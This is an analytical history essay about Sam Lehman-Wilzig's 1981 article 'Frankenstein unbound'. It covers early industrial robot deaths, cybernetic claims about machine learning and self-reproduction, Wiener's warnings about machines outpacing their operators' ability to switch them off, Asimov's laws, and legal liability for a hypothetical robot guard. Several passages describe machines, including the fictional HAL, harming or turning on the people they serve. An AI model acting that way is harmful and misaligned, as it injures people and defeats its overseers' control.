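# Sam Lehman-Wilzig's 1981 forecast of harms from autonomous artificial intelligence

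## The 1981 article and the machines of its time

In December 1981 Sam Lehman-Wilzig, a political scientist at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, published *Frankenstein unbound*, an article about what the law should do when intelligent machines hurt people. Lehman-Wilzig (1981) wrote that the story of a creature that turns on its creator is centuries old, but that only the recent "cybernetic revolution" had brought it into "the realm of the possible". According to the abstract, he reviewed the powers that machines already had, or that theorists had proved they could have, and sorted the harm they might do into four kinds. He then searched existing branches of law for principles that could be used in a future law of intelligent machines.

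The forecast depends on two ideas, autonomy and unintended harm. Autonomy is a machine's capacity to choose how it acts without step-by-step human instruction, and it does not require consciousness. Unintended harm is injury that neither the machine's maker nor its user meant it to cause. Lehman-Wilzig expected the two to occur together, though either can occur without the other. For example, a factory press can crush a hand without having any autonomy, and a chess program has a little autonomy but hurts nobody.

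Lehman-Wilzig came to the subject from outside engineering and law. Most of his work concerns political communication and Israeli politics, especially public protest. His writing on technology is a sideline, and the *Future Technology & Society* page of his website lists only four items. The oldest, from 1977, compares the science fiction writers Robert Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke as predictors of the future. The others are the 1981 article, a 1983 chapter on political participation and a 2000 paper on automatic translation. His interest in fiction as a kind of forecast carried over into the 1981 article on AI, which, according to its abstract, uses illustrations from both "cybernetic research and science fiction".

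Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, traced the article to a paper on possible legal futures for AI that Lehman-Wilzig presented at a 1979 international symposium called "The Humanities in a Computerized World". Lehman-Wilzig revised and expanded the paper for *Futures*, a journal of forecasting and planning, where it appears on pages 442 to 457 of volume 13, number 6.

According to Harris, the first half of the article is mostly about the threats that powerful AI might pose to humanity. The second half is about law, and moves from treating robots as property to treating them as fully responsible legal entities, with animals, slaves and children among the precedents in between. Harris quotes Lehman-Wilzig calling this "jurisprudential speculation", something to which he thought the Anglo-Saxon legal tradition was "generally averse". On product liability, he could cite earlier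 writers who had applied the doctrine to computers. His notes on the other precedents seem to cover only their legal history, so applying the law on slaves or dangerous animals to machines was apparently his own idea.

Lehman-Wilzig drew most of his technical evidence from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication in animals and machines. Much of cybernetics concerned what a self-correcting system could do in principle, whatever it was made of. Proving that a system could do something differs from reporting what an existing machine does, and the article's abstract includes both in the phrase "actual (or theoretically proven) powers".

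Lehman-Wilzig uses "humanoid" to mean an artificially intelligent robot whose abilities approach a human being's, which nobody had built in 1981. He had mental abilities in mind. In a passage that Harris quotes, the humanoid "may gradually come to be looked on in quasi-human terms" as its intellect nears ours in moral, aesthetic, creative and logical matters.

### Factory arms, expert systems and game programs

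The robots at work around 1980 were mostly mechanical arms. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) quotes the Robot Institute of America's definition of a robot as a reprogrammable manipulator that moves materials, parts or tools "through variable programmed motions". Someone entered a sequence of movements, often with a hand-held control box called a teach pendant, and the arm repeated it until someone entered a new one.

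Such an arm was new because a factory could reassign it to different jobs, though only if people reprogrammed it. Kawasaki Robotics says in its company history that the first robot made in Japan, the Kawasaki-Unimate 2000, dates from 1969, and that manufacturers had until then automated their lines with a dedicated machine for each purpose.

America had few industrial robots at the time. According to *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, a bulletin from the CDC, the US public health agency, an American workplace first used one in 1961, and by 1982 the country had about 6,200, or some 22% of the world total. They welded, sprayed paint and loaded machine tools. Most were "blind and insensate", as Esquire's *Industrial Robots* (1983) put it, and could not detect a person stepping in front of them, though engineers were working on vision and touch.

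Some software had the judgment that these arms lacked, at least in part. An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists to a case, such as a patient's symptoms or a geological survey. McNally and Inayatullah assessed these programs in 1988 in *Technology, Culture and Law in the 21st Century*. They were futures researchers for the Hawaii courts who believed that robots would one day have rights, so they had no motive to play the technology down. They took a list of seven things a human expert does from Randall Davis of MIT and judged that computers could do the first three: solve problems, explain results and learn from experience. Computers could not yet reprogram themselves or break a rule when a case called for it. They also quoted the remark that no existing program could tell a dish from a cup. The programs Lehman-Wilzig could have seen when he wrote his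 article seven years earlier were presumably weaker.

Game-playing programs came nearest to autonomy. A typical chess program generated the legal moves, looked some way ahead along each, scored the resulting positions and played the move with the best score. The programmer wrote the method but did not know which move it would produce. The philosopher Paul Taylor, whom Harris quotes, grouped chess computers with assembly-line robots and self-monitoring satellites as machines that work in a "quasi-autonomous, self-regulating manner". That seems about right for the chess program, which did choose, though only among moves on a board. Even "quasi-autonomous" overstates the independence of a robot arm running through a fixed sequence.

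In 1981, the programs that made choices did not control machines strong enough to kill a person. Lehman-Wilzig forecast what would happen once engineers combined the two.

### The first deaths

Industrial robots had already begun to kill people. Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, died in January 1979 inside a five-storey automated storage system, where one-ton carts with mechanical arms moved castings on and off the shelves. According to *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983), an Associated Press report in the Michigan Daily, witnesses at the trial said that the system had apparently been miscounting its stock. Williams was therefore asked to climb up and get the parts himself, and the arm of one of the carts hit him in the head.

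Sullivan (1987) wrote for the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* that Williams had gone in to investigate a malfunction when a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. Sources also differ on the date, with the court giving 26 January and the newspaper and the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* giving 25 January.

The estate sued Litton, the manufacturer, for negligent design and for failing to warn of the danger; the family complained that the robot lacked even a warning noise. A jury awarded $10 million in August 1983. Litton settled for less, then tried to recover the money from Ford, arguing that Ford had promised to train its workers and to keep them out of the storage area unless a lock-out system was on. Levin (1989), writing for the Michigan Supreme Court in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, rejected the claim. Levin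 called the cart a "malfunctioning robotic machine", but the dispute was over which company had been careless, and the machine was treated as a piece of equipment.

The second well-known death happened at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan, on 4 July 1981. Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker, climbed over a safety barrier to check a faulty robot. Opening the barrier would have cut the power, but climbing over it did not. He seems to have switched the robot on by accident, and it pinned him against a neighbouring machine. *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*, a Los Angeles Times article, reported that the International Labor Organization later cited what is evidently this accident and blamed most robot mishaps on human error.

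Neither death can have influenced the 1981 article much. Japanese officials made the Akashi case public only in December 1981, the same month *Futures* published the article. Williams had died earlier, but his case became famous through press reports of the 1983 verdict. Lehman-Wilzig was reasoning from laboratory results, theory and fiction.

A third case, again in Michigan, has the fullest account from investigators of what such a machine was doing when it killed someone. In July 1984 a die-casting operator with 15 years' experience entered the working area of a robot that took castings out of a press, dipped them in a tank and fed them into a trimmer. The cycle had 27 programmed steps and lasted about a minute. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel pole, which the company had installed to restrain the arm if it moved erratically. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest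 because, as Sanderson and colleagues explain, the controller was still executing its "programmed path of motion". Co-workers failed to free him with the first teach pendant and had to bring one from another robot. He died five days later. The investigators' proposed remedies included a software routine, which this robot lacked, that reverses the arm when it meets an obstruction.

Both Sanderson and colleagues and the CDC called this the first documented robot death in the United States, and McNally and Inayatullah repeated the claim, but Williams had died five years earlier. The CDC qualified its statement with "based on information available", and the investigators may not have known of the Ford case or may not have counted a storage cart as a robot. Most accounts also overstate the certainty that Williams was the first in the world. In May 1987, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Japan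 Workers Killed by Industrial Robots* that a Japanese Labor Ministry official had counted ten robot deaths in the preceding nine years. That period reaches back to 1978, and the report doesn't date the individual deaths, so at least one could have preceded Williams's.

The same official said that six of the ten died when a robot made an unexpected movement, such as turning left when it should have turned right. This counts against any claim that the robots always did what their programmers had told them to do, and it fits poorly with the labour organization's emphasis on human error. Still, a robot that turns the wrong way because of a fault has not chosen to do so. In the cases with a detailed record, the explanation lies in a program, a defect, a missing safeguard or a person standing where the designers had assumed nobody would be. These were accidents involving machines that had no autonomy.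 People argued about whether to blame the worker, the employer or the manufacturer, and Sanderson and colleagues thought the operator's behaviour may have been the major factor in the 1984 case.

*Beware of robots!*, a New Zealand newspaper item of June 1982, reported that a robot in a Japanese car factory "went beserk" and killed a man, and said that the fictional idea of robots as mechanical monsters was coming close to reality. The worker who died in 1984 had affectionately nicknamed his robot "Robby", and the investigators worried that treating the machine as a teammate might distract a worker from its dangers. Both reactions attributed a character to the robot arm, which only followed a sequence of 27 steps.

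### Who read the article

*Frankenstein unbound* was cited only seven times before 2007, by Harris's count from Google Scholar. Two American lawyers, Marshal Willick in 1983 and Robert Freitas in 1985, wrote about whether computers and robots could have rights, but the earliest citation Harris found of Lehman-Wilzig on the legal future of machines was in a 1987 book by a writer named Hu, which gave brief advice to software engineers and managers. By April 2026, Bar-Ilan's page for Lehman-Wilzig showed 58 citations of the article in Scopus. The two databases' counts are not strictly comparable, but most of the 58 citations must date from 2007 or later.

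Most of these later readers were interested in robot rights and legal status. McNally and Inayatullah, who called the article a landmark, quoted it at length as evidence that robots might count as alive, and used its legal precedents to consider what robots could one day claim in court. Harris mentions a 2007 paper that cites it in a section on the rights of AI robots, and a 2009 paper that cites it while discussing how people should treat conscious robots. Harris was writing a history of AI rights and looked most closely at readers interested in that subject, so the sample favors them. Even so, hardly anyone on Harris's list treated the article as a forecast of harm.

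As Harris reads him, Lehman-Wilzig was asking how society should adjust to machines. He did not ask for moral concern on their behalf. As far as Harris could tell, the 1981 article was the only one he wrote on the subject. Lehman-Wilzig did touch on the standing of robots in his notes. In one, he asks whether shooting a humanoid would be murder. In another, he reports a prediction by the psychologist N. S. Sutherland that people in the twenty-first century would be debating whether AI robots should vote, and comments that from the vote "it is but a small step to AI leadership".

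## Why Lehman-Wilzig expected machines to act on their own

Lehman-Wilzig thought the "present powers of AI machines" were "both impressive and worrisome". He supported this with a list of six things that researchers in cybernetics had "already created or proven" a machine could do, which McNally and Inayatullah reprinted with its sources. According to the list, a machine could:

- imitate any other machine
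- show curiosity, and recognise itself and others of its kind
- learn from its mistakes
- be as creative and purposive as a person
- reproduce itself, in one version by something like evolution
- repair itself and so last indefinitely

The books he cited for these powers first appeared between 1950 and 1966, so the newest was 15 years old by 1981. He summed up by quoting a line from a popular 1971 book by David Rorvik, which described a breed of robots that could "see, read, talk, learn, and even feel". The factory robots of 1981 fell far short of that, and most could not see.

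### Walter's tortoises

The claim about curiosity and recognition came from *The Living Brain* (1953) by W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol. Walter built two small wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises and showed to the press in December 1949. He wanted to test whether complicated behaviour could come from a few parts with many connections between them. *The first biologically inspired robots* (Holland, 2003) explains how the tortoises worked, using Walter's unpublished notes and a circuit diagram.

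Each tortoise had a photocell, a touch switch, two vacuum tubes that stood in for nerve cells, and two motors, one for driving and one for steering. The photocell always pointed the same way as the front wheel. In the dark, the steering motor kept turning both, so the tortoise crept forward in loops while the photocell swept the room. When the photocell detected a moderate light, a relay stopped the steering and put the driving motor on full power, so the tortoise drove towards the light. A very bright light restarted the steering, and the tortoise veered away. If its shell hit something, the touch switch fed the output of the tubes back into their input. The circuit then oscillated about once a second, and the tortoise alternately pushed and turned until it was free.

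Walter had also fitted a small lamp to show him when the steering motor was running. Walter (1953) explained in *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, an appendix to his book, that the lamp went out whenever light stopped the steering. In front of a mirror, the photocell detected the lamp's reflection, so the steering stopped and the lamp went out. With the reflection gone, both came back on and the cycle repeated, making the tortoise flicker and jig at its reflection. Two tortoises that met face to face behaved similarly, because each put out its own lamp on detecting the other's.

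Walter wrote in 1950 that a biologist who saw an animal do this could fairly credit it with "a capacity for self-recognition". He meant that the behaviour would meet an outside observer's test for self-recognition, but the circuit contained nothing that represented the tortoise. Lehman-Wilzig was also careful, and explained self-recognition as machines reacting "to the sight of themselves".

The evidence that the mirror dance happened as Walter described it is rather weak. In the photograph usually given as proof, Elsie carries a candle to trace its path, and the candle is much brighter than the lamp. Holland thought the trace looked more like a robot approaching the candle's reflection and bumping into the glass. A web article, *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance*, repeats a second-hand report that a laboratory in Bristol could not satisfactorily reproduce the dance with replicas.

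In a mid-1950s talk quoted in the same article, Walter admitted that the mirror behaviour was "quite frankly, surprising to us", although he and his colleagues should have been able to predict it. He had designed the whole circuit himself. If he remembered correctly, even a machine with two vacuum tubes and no ability to learn could do something its maker had not planned.

Walter later wrote that a tortoise could neither reproduce nor learn from experience, though a similar model could learn. The tortoises had one of the six powers and lacked at least two others. Lehman-Wilzig's list combines the abilities of several machines, some of which existed only on paper.

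### Learning and purpose

Lehman-Wilzig cited *God and Golem, Inc.*, by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, on how machines learn. Wiener (1960) had described how IBM's checkers program learned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. The program gave a weight to each factor in its scoring, such as pieces gained or mobility. From time to time it stopped playing and used the record of earlier games to work out which weights best matched the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this it could beat its programmer, though it was still clumsy in the endgame. Wiener concluded that such machines are not completely under their makers' control.

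Arthur Samuel, who wrote the program, disagreed. Four months later he replied in *Science* that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions a machine seemed to have were the programmer's own, or followed from them by rules the programmer had written. Wiener had already rejected this view at the start of his own paper.

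Samuel chose the program's goal, its method and the factors it could consider. But he did not choose the weights it used to beat him, and he could have predicted its moves only by doing the same calculations himself. That is enough to support Wiener's claim about control, even though Samuel was right that the program had no wants of its own.

The evidence that machines could be "purposive" is weaker. Lehman-Wilzig took the idea that they look for "purposes which they can fulfill" from the 1954 edition of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*, probably from the discussion of the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby that this edition added. Ashby's best-known machine, the homeostat, changed its own wiring at random whenever its readings went out of bounds, until they settled. It found a stable state that nobody had specified, but this is far from having purposes as a person has them.

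Lehman-Wilzig had a low standard for creativity. McNally and Inayatullah quote him as calling it the "juxtaposing of previously existing information", which many quite simple programs could do.

### Von Neumann's paper machines

Lehman-Wilzig drew on the mathematician John von Neumann for the claims that machines can imitate other machines and reproduce themselves. The claim about imitation, from *The Computer and the Brain*, rests on Alan Turing's proof that a single suitably designed computer, with the right instructions and unlimited memory, can do any calculation that any other computer can. The proof is sound but covers only calculation, so a computer can simulate a forklift without being able to lift anything. Imitation also doesn't make a machine autonomous, because someone still has to supply the instructions.

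Von Neumann's work on self-reproduction appeared after his death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Arthur Burks edited from two unfinished manuscripts. Von Neumann noted that a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, which suggests that machines can only produce simpler machines. Yet living things can produce offspring as complicated as themselves. He looked for an answer to this puzzle in what he called "paper automata", machines defined entirely by logical rules.

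His design has three parts. Part A builds any machine X when given a coded description of it, written φ(X). Part B copies descriptions. Part C controls the other two. The machine starts out with a description of itself attached:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

C first has B copy the description. A then builds a new A + B + C from one copy, which uses up that copy. Finally, C attaches another copy to the new machine and releases the machine. If B makes three copies, one remains with the parent, which can then repeat the process.

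*Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969) describes the two settings in which von Neumann placed this design. In the first, the machine floats on a lake among an endless supply of girders, switches, artificial muscles, and cutting and welding parts. Von Neumann ignored fuel and energy in this version. The second is an infinite grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. At each step, a square's next state depends on its present state and those of its four neighbours. A "machine" on this grid is a pattern of states. Von Neumann stopped work on the grid version in about 1953, when the design was nearly done, and Burks completed it.

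Burks judged that von Neumann had "essentially solved" the problem of what logical organization is sufficient for a machine to reproduce itself. This was an achievement in mathematics, but neither version was a physical machine. Burks thought the moving parts in the lake version were too far from real physics and chemistry to be of much interest.

Lehman-Wilzig claimed more about machine evolution than his source did. He wrote that machines could reproduce in five ways, the last of which allowed "highly efficient, complex, powerful automata" to evolve from "inefficient, simple, weak" ones. He presented this as a proven ability, but the quoted words come from Burks's commentary in the 1966 book, where they describe a problem that von Neumann had raised and not solved. Burks called the five ways "models" of self-reproduction, and von Neumann had worked out only the grid version in detail.

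Von Neumann did show that such a machine could pass on a random change. Suppose its description includes a fourth part, D, which plays no role in reproduction. If the description of D contains an error, the offspring has a different D but can still reproduce and pass the error on. An error in the description of A, B or C leaves the offspring sterile, and he expected most random changes to be fatal. Inherited errors make machines vary, but they don't explain how better machines would replace worse ones. He also thought that machines above some minimum size, which he guessed was in the millions of parts, could build others more complex than themselves.

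Lehman-Wilzig took the sixth power, self-repair, from Michael Arbib's *Brains, Machines and Mathematics* (1964). In *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, Shannon (1958) listed self-repair and self-reproduction among the biological phenomena that automata theorists hoped to duplicate in a machine. Even if an idealised machine can repair itself forever, a real robot needs spare parts and power, which people can refuse to supply.

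### Kemeny and Weizenbaum

Lehman-Wilzig next asked whether such machines were alive. He relied on *Man and the Computer* (1972) by John Kemeny, a mathematician and co-inventor of the programming language BASIC. Kemeny gave six criteria for separating living from inanimate matter: metabolism, locomotion, reproducibility, individuality, intelligence and a "natural" composition. According to Lehman-Wilzig, Kemeny concluded that machines clearly meet all six.

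This is hard to accept, because self-reproducing machines of von Neumann's kind existed only on paper, and it is unclear how an artificial machine could have a natural composition. Kemeny's views on reproduction were also not independent of von Neumann's, since his 1955 *Scientific American* article, "Man Viewed as a Machine", was based on von Neumann's lectures and part of the manuscript that Burks later edited. In a 2020 comment on the Dijkstra's Cry website, egdaylight gives that article as an example of confusing logical machines with physical ones, because Kemeny called Turing's machines "clumsy and slow" when an abstract machine has no speed. A 1976 review of the 1972 book in *Creative Computing* called its discussion of the computer as a new species "speculation".

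Lehman-Wilzig also quotes Joseph Weizenbaum, whose view carries more weight because he was a critic of AI. In the 1960s Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out key phrases and rearranging what people typed, and he was shocked when people became emotionally involved with it. In the passage Lehman-Wilzig quotes from *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum accepted that a computer could be complex and autonomous enough to count as an "organism". He saw "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" it might in principle reach, though he did not expect this in the "visible future". His concession removes one objection to the forecast, that machine intelligence must stop at some fixed level, but it gives no reason to expect a dangerous machine soon.

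### From powers to autonomy

In the passage that McNally and Inayatullah reprinted, Lehman-Wilzig doesn't explain how the six powers lead to machines that act on their own. The abstract of his paper goes straight from the powers to the harms. The reasoning that connects them seems to be that a machine that learns will change the rules it acts on, and if it can also alter itself and choose purposes, less and less of what it does will come from its original instructions. Eventually it would do things that its maker did not specify and might have forbidden.

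Wiener's 1960 paper gives another argument for a similar conclusion. A slaveholder wants a slave who is obedient and intelligent enough to be useful, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener imagined a clever Greek slave who ends up directing a duller Roman master. In another 1960 paper, which Harris quotes, he wrote that a more intelligent slave will insist more on "his own way of doing things".

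There is no evidence that Lehman-Wilzig used this argument in 1981. McNally and Inayatullah's notes list two of Wiener's books among his sources but not the 1960 papers, and Harris discusses Wiener and Lehman-Wilzig without connecting them on this point.

The comparison with slavery also has a weakness. A human slave has wishes of his own before anyone gives him an order, whereas the checkers program became better than Samuel at the game without acquiring any wish to disobey him. But part of the argument still holds, because to benefit from a helper that is better than you at a task, you have to give up some control over how it does the task.

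The inference from the six powers is weak on timing. Von Neumann described his own results as "existence theorems", and proving that something can exist does not establish when anyone will build it or at what cost. Lehman-Wilzig nevertheless called "the physical expansion of robotic powers" inexorable. Wiener was more cautious: he reported that friends expected a machine to play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, but declined to predict this himself.

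Lehman-Wilzig also did not need to discuss life. The checkers program played in ways its author had not specified, even though it had no metabolism and could not move or reproduce.

Lehman-Wilzig could reply that his forecast needs only this weaker claim. If makers cannot foresee everything a learning machine will do, the law has a problem whether or not the machine is alive or has a will. This reply seems right, so his case can rest on learning, which engineers had demonstrated by 1960, and does not need self-reproduction, self-repair or Kemeny's criteria.

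However, the weaker claim supports a more modest forecast. Samuel's program could surprise him only with legal moves in checkers, because he had limited what it could change and what it could do. How far a learning machine departs from its maker's plans depends on how much the maker leaves open, and how much damage it can do depends on what it controls. Wiener pointed out that a machine can also get beyond its operators' control by working faster than they can follow, even if it is no cleverer than they are. In that case, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

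## The Frankenstein story and harms no maker intended

Lehman-Wilzig's forecast follows a pattern he took from fiction, in which a creature turns on its creator. Cybernetics persuaded him that this could now happen. He defended the use of fiction in a passage that Bertolini (2013) quotes in *Robots as Products*, arguing that people cannot tell in advance what is truly impossible from what is "merely fantastic". They must therefore consider every possibility, and science fiction helps to outline the problem. Bertolini, an Italian scholar of private law, disagreed. He thought science fiction should not guide legal analysis, because it gives no better estimate of what engineers will build.

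Bertolini's objection is fair if the aim is to judge how likely a harm is. Lehman-Wilzig used stories for an easier task, listing the kinds of harm that might occur. But writers choose plots that make good stories, so a list drawn from fiction will probably include too many revolts and too few misread instructions.

The article shares its title with Brian Aldiss's 1973 novel *Frankenstein Unbound*, in which a man from the twenty-first century travels back to 1816 and meets Mary Shelley and Victor Frankenstein. Harris treats the title as a reference to the fiction of past centuries and does not mention Aldiss. Lehman-Wilzig and Aldiss could have chosen it independently, since Shelley subtitled her novel *The Modern Prometheus* and her husband Percy wrote *Prometheus Unbound*.

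### What happens in Shelley's novel

Victor Frankenstein means no harm. He hopes to banish disease and create a new species that will be grateful to him. But when the creature opens its eyes, its appearance horrifies him and he runs away. The creature is gentle at first. It learns to speak and read by watching a family through a gap in a wall, but the family drives it off when it shows itself. It kills Victor's young brother only after this. It then asks Victor to make it a mate, and when he destroys the half-finished female, it kills his closest friend and his bride.

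*Do we need Asimov's Laws?* (2014) points out that the novel differs from several famous film versions, in which something goes wrong while Frankenstein is making the creature. In the novel, he makes it successfully, and it turns violent because nobody accepts it as a human being.

Victor intends none of these deaths, but the creature does, and it chooses its victims to hurt him. Lehman-Wilzig's article also covers harm that a creation intends and its maker does not. Its abstract describes a "specific emphasis on 'humanoid' criminality", and most serious crimes require intent.

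The abstract also mentions four general categories of harmful behaviour but does not name them. Harris refers to the categories without naming them, and McNally and Inayatullah do not mention them. Bertolini quotes Lehman-Wilzig's conclusion that "robot freedom must lead to some harmful behaviour even if well intentioned", which suggests that the categories included harm done by robots that were not hostile.

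### The danger of obedience

A machine can hurt people against its maker's wishes in two ways. It can develop purposes of its own, as Shelley's creature does, or it can follow its instructions exactly when its maker forgot to mention something that any person would have taken for granted.

Norbert Wiener illustrated the danger of obedience with "The Monkey's Paw", a 1902 story by W. W. Jacobs that he retold in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). A couple use a magic paw to wish for £200. Soon afterwards, a man from their son's employer tells them that factory machinery has killed their son and offers them £200 in compensation. Wiener argued that a goal-seeking machine, like such magic, would do what people asked for, regardless of what they meant. He warned that anyone who programs a machine to win a war must first think hard about what they mean by winning.

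Lehman-Wilzig cited the book when discussing machine learning, but the monkey's paw does not appear in the passages that Harris or McNally and Inayatullah quote.

The Frankenstein story draws attention to machines with purposes of their own and makes disobedience look like the warning sign. It obscures the danger of a machine that obeys an instruction it has misread, because Victor never gives the creature an instruction that it could misread. The creature would probably have killed nobody if Victor had looked after it or the family had taken it in. In "The Monkey's Paw", kindness to the paw would not have saved the son, whose parents needed to word their wish better.

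The story can also distort accounts of accidents in which the machine had no autonomy. Wein (1992), a professor at Brooklyn Law School, complained in *The Responsibility of Intelligent Artifacts* that the world's press had made the 1981 death in Japan seem close to a robot uprising. He thought the death was much like being killed by stepping in front of a speeding car. Robert Freitas, in *The Legal Rights of Robots* (1985), joked that the Litton machine in Michigan had "stalked and killed" a worker who trespassed on its turf.

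*Artificial Stupidity* (2020) criticises more broadly what it calls "Frankenstein Syndrome". It argues that certain companies and intellectuals have an interest in exaggerating the intelligence of artificial agents, and that this exaggeration distracts people from the more pressing danger of machines with poor judgement. The robot arms of the 1980s and a literal-minded servant would both fit that description better than Shelley's creature, which is eloquent and plans its revenge carefully.

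### Asimov's safeguards

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov objected to the Frankenstein plot 40 years before Lehman-Wilzig used it. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993), which examines the robot stories as a thought experiment, quotes his complaint about a "dull hundred-times-told tale" in which robots destroy their creator. Asimov accepted that knowledge has dangers but did not think people should retreat from it. From 1940 he wrote instead about robots that were "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers", and he assumed the engineers would build in safeguards.

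Asimov's safeguards were the Three Laws of Robotics. Under the First Law, a robot must not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm by doing nothing. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless that would break the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. In the stories, manufacturers build these laws into every robot's brain, so a robot cannot decide to ignore them. Asimov called the fear that robots will rise up against their creators the "Frankenstein complex". Robohub's *The original I, Robot had a Frankenstein complex* explains that his characters credit the Three Laws with giving people enough confidence in robots to overcome this fear.

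The best argument against Asimov's view comes from his own stories. In "Runaround", the first story to state the laws, two men on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium from a pool. They give the order casually, so the Second Law has only a weak effect, and the manufacturer has strengthened the Third Law because the robot was expensive. At a certain distance from the pool, the danger exactly balances the order, so the robot runs in circles around it while the men's protection from the sun fails.

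Clarke collected other cases. A robot told to pull a bar "firmly" uses its full strength, bends the bar and ruins the controls of an important experiment. A mind-reading robot tells people what they want to hear because it counts hurt feelings as injury. In a later novel, the characters realise that whoever designs a robot decides what it will recognise as human, so the First Law protects only people who fit that description.

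Asimov invented these failures for his stories, and he said the laws were just ambiguous enough to supply him with new ones. The failures therefore don't show how often real safeguards would fail, but they do show that a robot unable to rebel can still do damage. The robot with the bar made the same kind of mistake as the monkey's paw. Asimov's laws are much less useful against a robot that misunderstands them than against one that wants to hurt people.

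Asimov's laws also depend on makers choosing to include them. Nobody could sell an armed robot guard that obeyed the First Law, because it would not shoot people.

### One robot guard under six kinds of law

Lehman-Wilzig thought that courts might treat intelligent machines first as products, then as dangerous animals, slaves, people of diminished capacity, children and finally agents. McNally and Inayatullah, who summarised his list, imagined a robot guard that shoots an intruder. They used the example only to explain product liability, but it can also illustrate the other categories.

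If the guard is a product, it is simply a complicated machine, and its manufacturer is liable for the shooting. Importers, wholesalers, retailers, repairers, installers, inspectors and certifiers may be liable too. McNally and Inayatullah expected manufacturers to argue one day that the robot had reprogrammed itself since the sale or been reprogrammed by its new owner. They also wondered whether the firm that made the arm or the person who wrote the software should pay.

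A court that treats the guard as a dangerous animal assumes that it moves and reacts by itself, and holds its keeper responsible for the harm it does. Lehman-Wilzig (2007) returned to these categories in a published talk on the rights of future artificial beings, which Harris seems to have missed. He explained that ancient Jewish law required an owner to supervise a goring ox much more closely than a docile sheep. On his reading, the ancients believed that animals were conscious but lacked volition, the ability to choose how to behave. An armed guard would count as a goring ox from its first day, so its owner could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

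Slaves were also property, but they could make choices and understand the consequences. According to Lehman-Wilzig, Jewish law therefore did not hold the master liable for a slave's actions. Roman law agreed for crimes but made the master liable in civil cases. Wein adds that early Roman law required the master to hand the slave over to the injured party, and later law let him pay compensation instead. Under the early rule, the intruder's family might receive the robot. American slave law ruled out civil liability when a slave caused harm in self-defence, so the family might get nothing if the intruder had attacked the guard first.

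McNally and Inayatullah expected courts to choose slavery, given how powerful groups have treated others. They thought an owner might then try to escape blame by arguing that the robot had understood what it was doing. If that argument succeeded, it would also strengthen the robot's claim to bring its own cases.

Diminished capacity covers people who are legally independent but less able than others to start an action or to understand its consequences. No owner is automatically liable for what such a person does. The guard itself would have to answer for the shooting, and could offer its poor understanding as an excuse. If a court accepted the excuse, the family would need to find a human who had been careless, perhaps whoever gave the guard a gun. McNally and Inayatullah doubted that the category would suit robots, which they expected to be highly intelligent, and worried instead about robots'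 moral judgement.

They preferred to compare a robot to a child, a "whiz kid" with high intelligence but little wisdom. Lehman-Wilzig also distinguished children from mentally disabled adults because a child's intelligence can far exceed its ability to make decisions. A robot guard like this could identify an intruder perfectly and still not understand why it should not shoot. Whoever was responsible for the robot would be liable for supervising it poorly. Some legal systems might go further and hold that person liable without proof of carelessness, as they do with parents.

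Agency, the last category, covers someone who acts on another person's behalf. In 2007 Lehman-Wilzig contrasted an agent with a servant. A butler is a servant because he dresses his employer as the employer wishes. An airline pilot is an agent because passengers tell the pilot where to go but not how to fly. A guard with orders to shoot anyone who crosses the fence is therefore a servant, because its owner chose the shooting. If the owner asked it only to keep people out and it decided to shoot, it acted as an agent. The owner would still normally be responsible for what it did within its authority.

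*Machines Without Principals* discusses HAL, the computer that murders astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and argues that an agent who defies instructions and goes off on "his own frolic" is no longer an agent in law. The owner of a robot guard may therefore have a defence if the guard leaves its post to settle a grudge, but probably not if it kills someone by following its orders too literally. Different people may thus have to pay for the harm in these two cases, which can be hard to tell apart. In Arthur C. Clarke's version of the story, for example, HAL turns on the crew because of a conflict in its own instructions.

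### Was the step from product to animal decisive?

Lehman-Wilzig admitted that moving the guard from product liability to the law on dangerous animals would make only a "relatively small" difference to who pays. He nevertheless called it "the most critical step", because he thought it would turn the machine into a legal entity with some kind of consciousness, and perhaps "some semblance of free will". Product liability, by contrast, treats a robot as inorganic matter and raises no awkward questions about its nature. Once the law on dangerous animals applied, he thought, further legal development would be "inevitable".

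The history of law does not support this. People have applied the rules on dangerous animals to oxen for thousands of years without beginning to treat oxen as slaves or agents. Courts have also blamed objects that nobody thought were conscious. Wein describes the English rule of the deodand, under which the Crown could confiscate a thing that had caused a death, and says that a railway locomotive was confiscated as late as 1842. Parliament abolished the rule in 1846. Admiralty judges also treated ships as offenders, though they knew that ships were not alive.

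Lehman-Wilzig could answer that robots, unlike oxen, would become cleverer. But then their growing abilities would be the reason for the law to change, and a court could respond to those abilities directly, without first classifying robots as animals.

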